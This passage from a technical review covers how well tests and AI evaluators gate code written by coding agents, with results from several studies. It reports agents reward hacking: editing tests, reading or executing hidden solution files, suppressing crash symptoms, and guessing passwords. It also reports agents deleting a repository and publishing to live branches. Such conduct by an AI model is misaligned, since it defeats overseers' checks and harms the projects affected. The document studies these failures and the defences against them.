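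Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and six other models. Most runs passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code still had a gap of 43 to 48 points, depending on how the harness chose which version to develop further. Weaker models had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

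Longer loops did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment, the same team had models try to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then measured whether real workloads ran faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible speed-up was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating every positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. One of their databases passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written each feature separately, and the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. By their own classification, failures like this far outnumber deliberate exploits. The hidden tests are also harder, so an honest worker of limited skill would leave a gap too. The distinction matters little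 for a gate, since the visible tests overstate the program's quality either way.

### Patches that stop the crash

Bug repair often depends on one visible test, the input that triggers the bug. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) collects 534 Linux kernel crashes. An automated tool found each crash by feeding the kernel unusual inputs, and saved a program that reproduces it. A patch counts as resolving the crash if the kernel can run that program 25 times without crashing.

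An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74% of the crashes, but its patch matched the developer's repair in structure and logic for only 20%. Some of the other patches skipped the faulty code, some hid the error by replacing a bad value with an acceptable one, and some left related parts of the kernel in an inconsistent state. But a patch can differ from the developer's and still be valid, so the share of valid repairs lies between 20% and 74%. A language model identified the matching patches. In a check on 79 earlier bugs, its labels agreed with those of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

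An experiment with Gemini 3 Pro gives better evidence of patches that only suppress symptoms. When the agent could run the crash test while it worked, it resolved 75% of the crashes instead of 58%, but the share of all its patches that matched the developer's barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%. If the extra successful patches had matched as often as the others, that share would have risen by about four points. The extra crashes may have been harder to repair properly, but Huang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to suppressed symptoms. When the agent was told which files the developer had changed, it resolved fewer crashes than it did with the crash test (69%) but matched the developer's patch more often (17%).

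### Results on 2026 models

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested five newer models on 89 practical command-line tasks. They placed each task's solution and grading tests in a folder the agent could access and automatically recorded every access. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened or altered the planted files.

| Added instruction | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
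|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 30.7% | 34.5% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 11.8% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit a possible information leak | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The top row overstates misconduct because a note in the folder explained what the files were but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 also told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. The second row is closer to a real project, where the team can prohibit shortcuts in general but can't list them in advance. Even an exact prohibition has limits, since GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that a ban on reading the files still allowed it to execute them.

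Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models, all but Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. These models took shortcuts on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A single "cheating rate" for a model is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat at a particular gate. The effect of difficulty also depends on the shortcut. The newer agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, whereas models in the ImpossibleBench study took more shortcuts on easier ones. That may be because fitting code to a wrong test requires some understanding of the project, while opening a file does not.

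Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model successfully cheats in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The card also describes faulty training tasks that presented a login screen without supplying a password, which rewarded models for guessing one. When Anthropic tested for this habit in other tasks with a login screen, every Claude model it tried guessed every time. The company removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

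### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is for the harness to keep its own copy of the tests and restore it before scoring. When Zhong and colleagues did this, edited tests no longer counted and honest performance held up, but other shortcuts, such as special-casing, still worked. Workers also can't correct a test that really is wrong, so they need a way to report it. Letting workers stop and flag a task for a person cut GPT-5's shortcut rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

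Known answers need the same protection as test files. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reran the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark with a stricter harness that limited access to existing fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91% to 82%.

Hidden tests protect against more cheating. With the tests hidden, almost no model passed ImpossibleBench's altered SWE-bench tasks, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. This supports the objection that withheld tests give the worker less to learn from. Zhao and colleagues instead added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one counts for nine points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More visible tests seem to help when the worker can write the right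 code and lacks only a signal that something is missing.

A reasonable compromise is to show the worker some tests of every kind, including combinations, and to hide others that use different inputs. Hiding a random sample of the same suite is weaker. Gabor and colleagues hid a random sample of up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 sound problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests, but three partial solutions by Claude Code did, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Nine other submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts, so they are false alarms in a study of cheating, but a gate should still reject all nine.

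Hidden tests also become less effective with repeated use. Each time the harness reports a hidden failure, the worker learns something about the test, and after enough rounds the hidden set works like a visible one. The team therefore has to maintain another set whose results the worker never sees.

Returning a counterexample instead of the test code reduces both problems. In the shop, the harness might report that with exactly 100 orders, the second page had a cursor to an empty third page, although the last page should have no cursor under the specification. The worker can diagnose that error without seeing how the test checks for it. Sion and April's harness returned reports of this kind, but their study can't show how well such reports guide repairs, because with a strong worker and precise specifications there was no evaluation gap to close.

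The kernel study is a reason for caution, because its agents received similar feedback, a message that the crash had recurred and a trace showing where. A worker given only a counterexample may patch just that one input. The report should name the broken requirement, and the harness should then test that requirement on fresh inputs, such as shops with 50, 150 and 1,000 orders. This takes more work than rerunning a fixed test, because someone has to write a rule that generates inputs and judges the results.

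Writing tests before the code prevents them from copying the code's mistakes, which happened with the generated tests in Charoosaei and colleagues' study. But the team must then settle names and interfaces in advance, and the tests can still contain mistakes. When a separate evaluator wrote tests from the specification alone in Sion and April's study, 1.9% of the tests required the wrong behavior, after correction for the harness defect. Writing the tests and running the repair loop used about 67,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per run, in addition to the tokens the worker used.

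Writing tests first also exposes ambiguities while they are still easy to resolve. In 91% of the runs, the evaluator raised at least one open question about the specification, such as whether an empty key for preventing duplicate payments is valid. The worker never raised that question in its own testing. Somebody at the shop could settle the meaning of "newest" in a minute at this stage, but after release the same answer could mean changing the code, the tests and any customer's program that relies on the order.

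## What makes an evaluator independent

If the shop's worker takes "newest first" to mean most recently changed, an evaluator that reads the words the same way will accept the wrong sort order. A second check helps only with errors that the first one misses. Teams can't know those errors in advance, so they separate the evaluator from the worker in ways that should lead the two to make different mistakes, such as starting a new session or using another company's model. Experiments support some of these separations, while others rest mainly on older engineering practice.

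### Four kinds of independence

Sion and April adapt IEEE 1012's technical, managerial and financial independence to agents, replacing financial independence with independence of incentive. Their definition of technical independence covers both what the evaluator has read and which model it runs on. These two properties need separate names because a team can have either without the other.

- Context independence means that the evaluator has seen none of the worker's reasoning: no conversation, plan, summary or tests. Both may read the specification.
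- Model independence means that the evaluator runs on a different model, one that developers trained separately.
- Management independence means that the worker, and the loop that runs it, cannot start, configure or stop the evaluator.
- Incentive independence means that nobody trains, instructs or selects the evaluator to get the worker's changes through the gate.

Many real arrangements have some of these and lack others:

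| Arrangement | Context | Model | Management | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker rereads its change in the same session | no | no | no | no |
| The harness gives the specification and code to a fresh session of the worker's model | mostly | no | yes | yes |
| The harness gives the worker's account of the change to another company's model | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The worker calls another company's model and writes its instructions | no | yes | no | doubtful |
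| The harness gives the specification and code to another company's model, with a prompt to keep releases on schedule | mostly | yes | yes | no |

Even an evaluator in a fresh session does not have a quite independent context, because the code reflects the worker's interpretation of the task. If a comment above the query explains that "newest" means most recently changed, the evaluator reads that interpretation before forming its own. Sion and April therefore have the evaluator write its first tests from the specification and freeze them before it sees the code.

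An evaluator built on another company's model still loses its context independence once it reads the worker's account of its work, because any misreading of the task is already in that account. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions an earlier pilot in which the later stages of a review pipeline could see the conclusions of the earlier ones and merely confirmed them. The pilot used one model throughout, so it is weak evidence about a worker and evaluator that use different models. Still, the harness can easily withhold the account until the evaluator has recorded its verdict.

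Models from different companies may still be very similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

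Management independence matters even when the evaluator is a script such as a linter, because a worker that can edit the linter's configuration can switch off the rule it has broken. For a language model, "incentive" means the rewards in the evaluator's training, the aims in its prompt, and the way a team chooses among evaluators. A team that keeps replacing evaluators that block many changes will end up with a lenient one, even if nobody intended that.

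Sion and April define these two kinds but don't test them, because their experiment varies only context and model. The practical case for management independence comes from how workers behave, since the models in the ImpossibleBench study edited tests when they could.

An evaluator can also lose its independence partway through a task. If it repairs a fault it found, it becomes a second worker, and its next verdict covers its own code. Under Sion and April's rule, the evaluator demonstrates defects and the worker repairs them.

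### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose one check misses a share p of the wrong changes and another misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both checks miss a share pq. The correlation r measures how far the real figure departs from that:

both miss = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

At r = 0 the misses are unrelated. When p and q are equal, r = 1 means that the checks miss exactly the same changes. If each check misses 20 of 100 wrong changes, the correlation has this effect:

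| Correlation r | Wrong changes that both miss | Caught by the second check among the 20 that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 60% of the wrong changes that get past the first (12 of 20). A team that had measured the second check on its own would expect it to miss 20% of them.

A less accurate second check can catch more of what the first check misses if their misses are less correlated. Suppose the first check misses 20% of problems. Adding a second check that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 8% undetected, while adding one that misses 35% with no correlation leaves 7%.

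Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks have no contact with each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose 80 of 100 faults are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 20 are hard and each check misses 80% of those. Each check then misses 20 faults on average. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the two checks both miss the same 0.2 easy faults and 12.8 hard ones on average, or 13 in total. If the misses were independent across all 100 faults, that total would be 4. The correlation between the misses is 0.56.

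Low correlation with the worker is useful only if the evaluator can also tell correct changes from incorrect ones. A coin toss is completely independent of the worker, but it rejects half of all correct changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed their own and one another's code, and none distinguished correct from incorrect implementations well enough to act as the gate.

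### Separately written programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared blind spots comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority result. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and did not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

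Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

A program written by a student in Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The correlation between their failures is 0.59, the highest possible at these failure rates, because two programs can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails.

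Some of the shared mistakes were natural. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem were harder, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misunderstandings. They didn't blame the specification, which had been corrected during earlier use. They also noted that the result concerned one small program and did not make the method useless.

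Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to agents from five coding tools, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Using different tools or languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs had some failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was a mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.

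Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. When two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake, the vote was wrong too.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when all three programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving the worker's model a new persona, such as "a sceptical reviewer", is unlikely to change which errors it misses. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, where a team most wants a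 second opinion.

These experiments compare programs with other programs rather than with an evaluator's verdicts. Their findings apply most directly to an evaluator that works out the expected result itself, because it is solving the same problem again.

### What a fresh context adds

Sion and April tested context independence on three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They planted 46 faults, each a local edit to a correct reference program that left the visible tests passing. They wrote the document and payment service themselves. Two models with no other writing role in the experiment wrote the room booking and equipment loan services, so that the result wouldn't depend only on faults that Sion and April had devised.

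Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and tested its own work. Fresh sessions of the same model then wrote tests under three arrangements, and GPT-5.5 wrote tests under one. The last column shows how many correct programs a gate would have blocked once the harness ran every test properly.

| Author of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All faults | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
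|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0 |
| Fresh session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 6 |
| Fresh session, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 6 |
| Fresh session, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 0 |

Sion and April preregistered their main comparison, which was between the worker's tests and a fresh evaluator that read the specification before the code. Of 46 faults, the evaluator caught 11 more often than the tests did, the tests caught one more often, and the other 34 tied (p = 0.006). On the two services that other models had written, the evaluator caught seven faults more often and the tests caught none more often. All seven were in the booking service. On the loans service, the worker and the fresh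 Claude sessions caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

However, the fresh evaluator had more than a fresh context. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per run only on tests, and the harness showed it small planted changes that its tests had missed so that it could add more tests. No condition gave the worker the same help in its own session, so some of the evaluator's advantage may come from a second round of testing rather than from the fresh context.

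The order of reading also mattered. An evaluator that saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults than one that saw only the specification. But it never flagged two points that the specification left open on purpose, one of which was whether an empty payment key is valid. Evaluators that began with the specification alone often did. When the code already settles a question, evaluators seem less likely to notice that the specification left it open. Writing tests in both stages keeps the advantages of each, but uses nearly twice as many tokens as the specification-only tests.

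The drawback was false rejection, which remained even after the correction for the harness defect. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the evaluators' tests checked for the wrong result, but a gate that requires every test to pass can reject correct work because of a single wrong test. If 1% of tests are wrong, a suite of 70 has about an even chance of containing at least one.

The two wrongful blocks that survived every correction came from tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters a computer can't encode. The specification left open whether the service should accept such passwords, and the reference program happened to accept them. Because every final program was correct, the experiment can't show how many wrong programs such a gate would have stopped.

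Other evidence for a fresh context is weaker. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more planted errors when it reviewed its work in a new session. Song audited the data and found that one of the same-session runs was unreliable. Without that run, the F1 score was 28.6% in the new session and 27.1% in the same session, a difference that chance could easily explain. F1 combines the share of errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. The two reviewers also had different information, because only the same-session reviewer could read the original request.

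A model keeps its own tendencies in a fresh session. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. They may simply have been approving nearly everything, so the researchers also had each model judge the others' wrong answers without knowing whose they were. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, and found that every model still favoured its own. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

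Even with its first answer hidden, a model that had been wrong repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time when it answered the question again from the image alone. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They had the model name one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then had a fresh session look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12% of the correctly accepted ones, so if most answers are right, the check may overturn more correct answers than wrong ones.

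Image questions differ from code, where a program can settle many disputes, and the strongest current models may behave differently. But the narrower check is easy to apply to code. To test whether "newest" means most recently created or most recently changed, the evaluator can create an old order, change it today, and see where the endpoint lists it.

### What another company's model adds

In Sion and April's study, the GPT-5.5 evaluator caught 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the worker's own tests. The Claude evaluator with the same two-stage task caught 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, 33 equally often, and none less often (p = 0.0005). Sion and April conclude that a separate context strengthened the evidence more than a separate model did.

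The comparison involves only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of changing company from that of changing ability or effort. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the Claude evaluator. It also blocked no correct programs once the harness ran properly, so it may have been more cautious about blocking programs as well as weaker at testing them.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to suspect that the reviewer's ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them, and returned a final version of each. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered the share for Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%. The difference between the two models is the same whichever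 one reviews, so it can't by itself explain the opposite results.

Song's later study appears to contradict Sion and April. It used ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews in fresh sessions together found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 22.

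At least part of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from mixing models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items where every session had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

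The two reviewers missed partly different errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but they had only 35 in common, and both missed 65 others. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. The formula gives a correlation of 0.31 between their misses, which is low enough for a second review to be useful but well above the zero expected of independent reviewers.

Song's data have several weaknesses. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best run. Across other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs still found more of the errors (45% to 57%) than the Claude pairs did (30% to 43%). The raw text of the Claude reviews no longer exists. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, partly by comparing words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so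 the matcher may have undercounted Claude's findings. In the run that Song excluded, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

Sion and April also compared one evaluator with another, while Song compared pairs. A weaker evaluator can still catch faults that its partner misses, but the Claude evaluator in Sion and April's study had already caught 95% of the faults, which left few for a second evaluator to catch. Sion and April tested only code, and in Song's study the better model depended on the material. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code, with an F1 score of 40.7% against 29.8% when both were given only the item, and worse on tutorials, with 24.5% against 40.7%. Sion and April's evaluators wrote tests that a program then ran, whereas Song's read the work and listed its errors.

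A broader study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), found that checkers from another model family helped most and that models checking their own answers helped least. In the study, 37 open models solved and checked puzzles, mathematics problems and knowledge questions. The researchers measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Self-checking may have helped least partly because recent reasoning models already check their work as they answer. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which left little for a second check by the same model to catch. None of the tasks involved building software, and the models are now old.

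Even models from different families share many errors. In Kim and colleagues' set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it marked shared errors as correct and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

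Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though they were still far from independent. But they counted failures on the same inputs, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, so it is unsettled whether stronger models will work better when paired with one another.

A team is better off testing candidate evaluators itself than choosing one by the company that made it. It can plant 50 realistic faults in its code, run each evaluator several times, and record which faults each one misses and which correct changes it rejects. A second company's model is worth paying for if it catches faults that a second session of the worker's model misses.

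### Responsibility for the whole

Adding evaluators doesn't always lead to more checking, because each one may leave a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using agents that built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

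In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review their work. They also told some reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. But reviewers still received each submission as one part of the program, and a part can be sound even when the assembled program sends sick patients home.

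To find out why the single agent did better than teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. After the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, it shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

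This supports their explanation, diffusion of responsibility, but does not prove it. The labelling model received each run's final result before it read the transcripts, so it lacked context independence itself, although it had to support each label with a quotation. When agents built a news recommender in another task, the team's gap was 3 to 17 points, and these behaviours consistently explained part of that gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models.

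The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one of the eight coders responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

That coder was not independent in any of the four senses, and its power to repair other agents' work conflicts with Sion and April's rule that an evaluator should only demonstrate defects. The two findings are compatible if the team treats the safety lead as a worker and keeps a separate evaluator at the gate. In the shop, one agent would be responsible for making the query, the cursor and the web page work together. The harness would then run every check on the assembled version, including that agent's last changes.

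## How model evaluators work and how much they help

Scripts can check that the shop's endpoint is fast and that its pages link together correctly, but only if someone has written a test for each requirement. A model evaluator can take requirements that have no tests, work out what each one means for the running product, and check whether the product meets it. It costs more than a script and its verdicts are less certain, so it should record evidence that people and programs can check.

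### One evaluation, step by step

The harness first freezes the worker's output. It saves an exact copy, gives the copy an identifier, and stops the worker from editing it, so that the verdict applies to a known version. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which a builder agent makes local copies of real websites for other agents to practise on and a separate agent checks each frozen version. After every repair, the system freezes the new version and repeats the affected checks.

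Next, the harness starts the evaluator in a fresh context and gives it the task and the worker's changes. The changes don't show what the worker left out, so the evaluator first lists the task's requirements. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tell their evaluator to weight each requirement from 1 to 3 and to name the property that a plausible but wrong solution would lack. For pagination, that property might be that following the cursors returns every order exactly once.

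The evaluator then runs the product through the interface its users will use. It works out the expected results from the specification, because calling the worker's own functions would repeat the worker's mistakes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a worker translated a program from COBOL into Python, and the two versions agreed on all the worker's test cases. The evaluator then tried a transaction that took an account below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, which made the record one character too long. The worker reproduced the fault and fixed it, and the program passed the benchmark's tests.

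For each requirement, the evaluator records the commands it ran and their output, so anyone who doubts the verdict can repeat them. A requirement counts as met only if a check demonstrated it, and the evaluator writes "unverified" when it can't run the decisive check. These rules make it harder for a model to approve work on a general impression.

If the evaluator rejects the work, it should report the steps to reproduce the failure, the expected result and the observed one. This gives the worker a specific failure to fix. The harness can also replay the steps, and if the failure doesn't recur, either the evaluator was wrong or the fault is intermittent.

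Finally, the evaluator must not change the work. Sion and April's reason was that it would then be judging its own code, but testing can also do damage by accident. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the harness prompted a worker to recheck a web deployment it had just finished. The worker published test content to the live branches, left it there, and failed the task. In another run, a worker deleted a repository to prepare for a clean test and lost the script that deployed the site. An evaluator with the same access could do the same harm, so giving it a disposable copy is safest.

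Here is a sample verdict on an invented version of the shop's pagination change. The specification requires orders to be sorted by date placed, newest first, but the worker sorted them by latest update.

| Requirement | Weight | What the evaluator did | What it observed | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the cursors returns every order once | 3 | Followed all the cursors in a shop with 120 orders | 120 different orders, on pages of 50, 50 and 20 | yes |
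| Newest orders come first, by date placed | 3 | Placed order 121, then order 122, then changed the address on 121 | 121 came first instead of 122 | no |
| The last page has no next cursor | 2 | Requested both pages in a shop with 100 orders | No cursor on page two | yes |
| A cursor still works after the customer logs in again | 2 | Tried to log out and back in | The login service did not start in the test copy | unverified |

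The evaluator rejects the frozen version. To reproduce the failure, the worker places two orders, changes the address on the first, and requests page one. The newer order should appear at the top, but the older one does.

The login check was indeterminate, so the harness should repeat it and return only the sorting fault to the worker. Zhang and colleagues' format records each requirement only as met or not met, so the worker would get the login requirement back as well.

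Xie and colleagues' records give a rough idea of how much a separate check adds. In 219 cases, the builder's own checks had passed. The evaluator rejected the work in 139 of these, but only 39 of the rejections came with concrete evidence of a defect, such as a copied site that still loaded images from outside and had broken files. In 24 other cases, the evaluator could not complete the comparison because the original site was inaccessible. The 39 rejections with evidence are a better measure of what the evaluator added than all 139, but still a rough one, because the builder and the evaluator had rarely run strictly matching checks. The evaluator accounted for about $78 of the $221 in recorded model costs.

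### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Three agents made up the 2026 system in which the worker and evaluator negotiated 27 criteria for a level editor. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator (the worker) built the product, and an evaluator checked it. For the game-making program, the planner specified 16 features and spread them over ten pieces of work. The planner left out technical detail because the engineer at Anthropic feared that an early mistake would spread into everything built on it. The worker and evaluator settled that detail in their negotiations, in which the worker proposed what to build and how to verify it.

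The evaluator operated the running program through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. It clicked through the pages as a user would and tested the program's API and database state. It then graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each against its own hard threshold.

The evaluator's findings were specific enough for the worker to act on without further investigation. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives several examples. One criterion required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with the selected tile. The evaluator found tiles only at the start and end of the drag, and traced the fault to a fill function that did not run properly when the user released the mouse button. Another criterion failed because the server read the word "reorder" in a web address as the number of an animation frame.

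A single agent given the same prompt took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The engineer could play the game made with the full system, though its physics were somewhat rough. This comparison can't show what the evaluator contributed, because the full system also had a planner and a much larger specification, and the engineer describes only one run of each.

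The early evaluators found real problems and then excused them. They also tested superficially and missed subtler faults. To correct this, the engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds, and even then the evaluator missed faults in deeply nested features. The engineer still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own work.

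Anthropic then released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the engineer simplified the system by removing one component at a time. The worker no longer needed the job divided into pieces, so the evaluator checked the whole product at the end of a build. The evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it remained useful on work at the limit of the model's ability. When the system built a music production program, the first check found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

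The costs of that run show where the money goes:

| Phase | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planning and first build | $71.54 |
| Three evaluations | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of revision | $42.77 |
| **Total** | **$124.70** |

The evaluations took 8% of the budget, or 43% including the revisions they prompted. A team that budgets only for the evaluator's own tokens will underestimate the total several times over. The extra work may be worthwhile when the faults are real, but a false rejection can trigger just as much work.

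### The grader in Claude's "outcomes" feature

Anthropic's platform for running agents also includes an evaluator as a standard feature. According to the feature's documentation, *Define outcomes*, a developer describes the desired result and supplies a rubric, a written list of criteria. The platform starts a grader in a separate context. The grader scores each criterion independently, and its explanation of what passed and failed goes back to the agent for the next attempt.

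The rubric largely determines how useful the grader is. The documentation recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce inconsistent scores. A developer without a rubric can give Claude an example of good work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria.

Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

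| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work meets the rubric, and the agent stops. |
| Needs revision | The agent starts another attempt. |
| Maximum iterations reached | The agent has used all its attempts. |
| Failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the task description. |
| Interrupted | Somebody stopped the run. |

A "failed" result points to a badly specified task rather than bad work. A harness that treated it as an ordinary rejection would give the worker an impossible job. There is no separate result for a check that could not run, so the developer has to look for such cases in the explanation. The grader's reasoning is hidden, so it is important for the rubric to ask for evidence.

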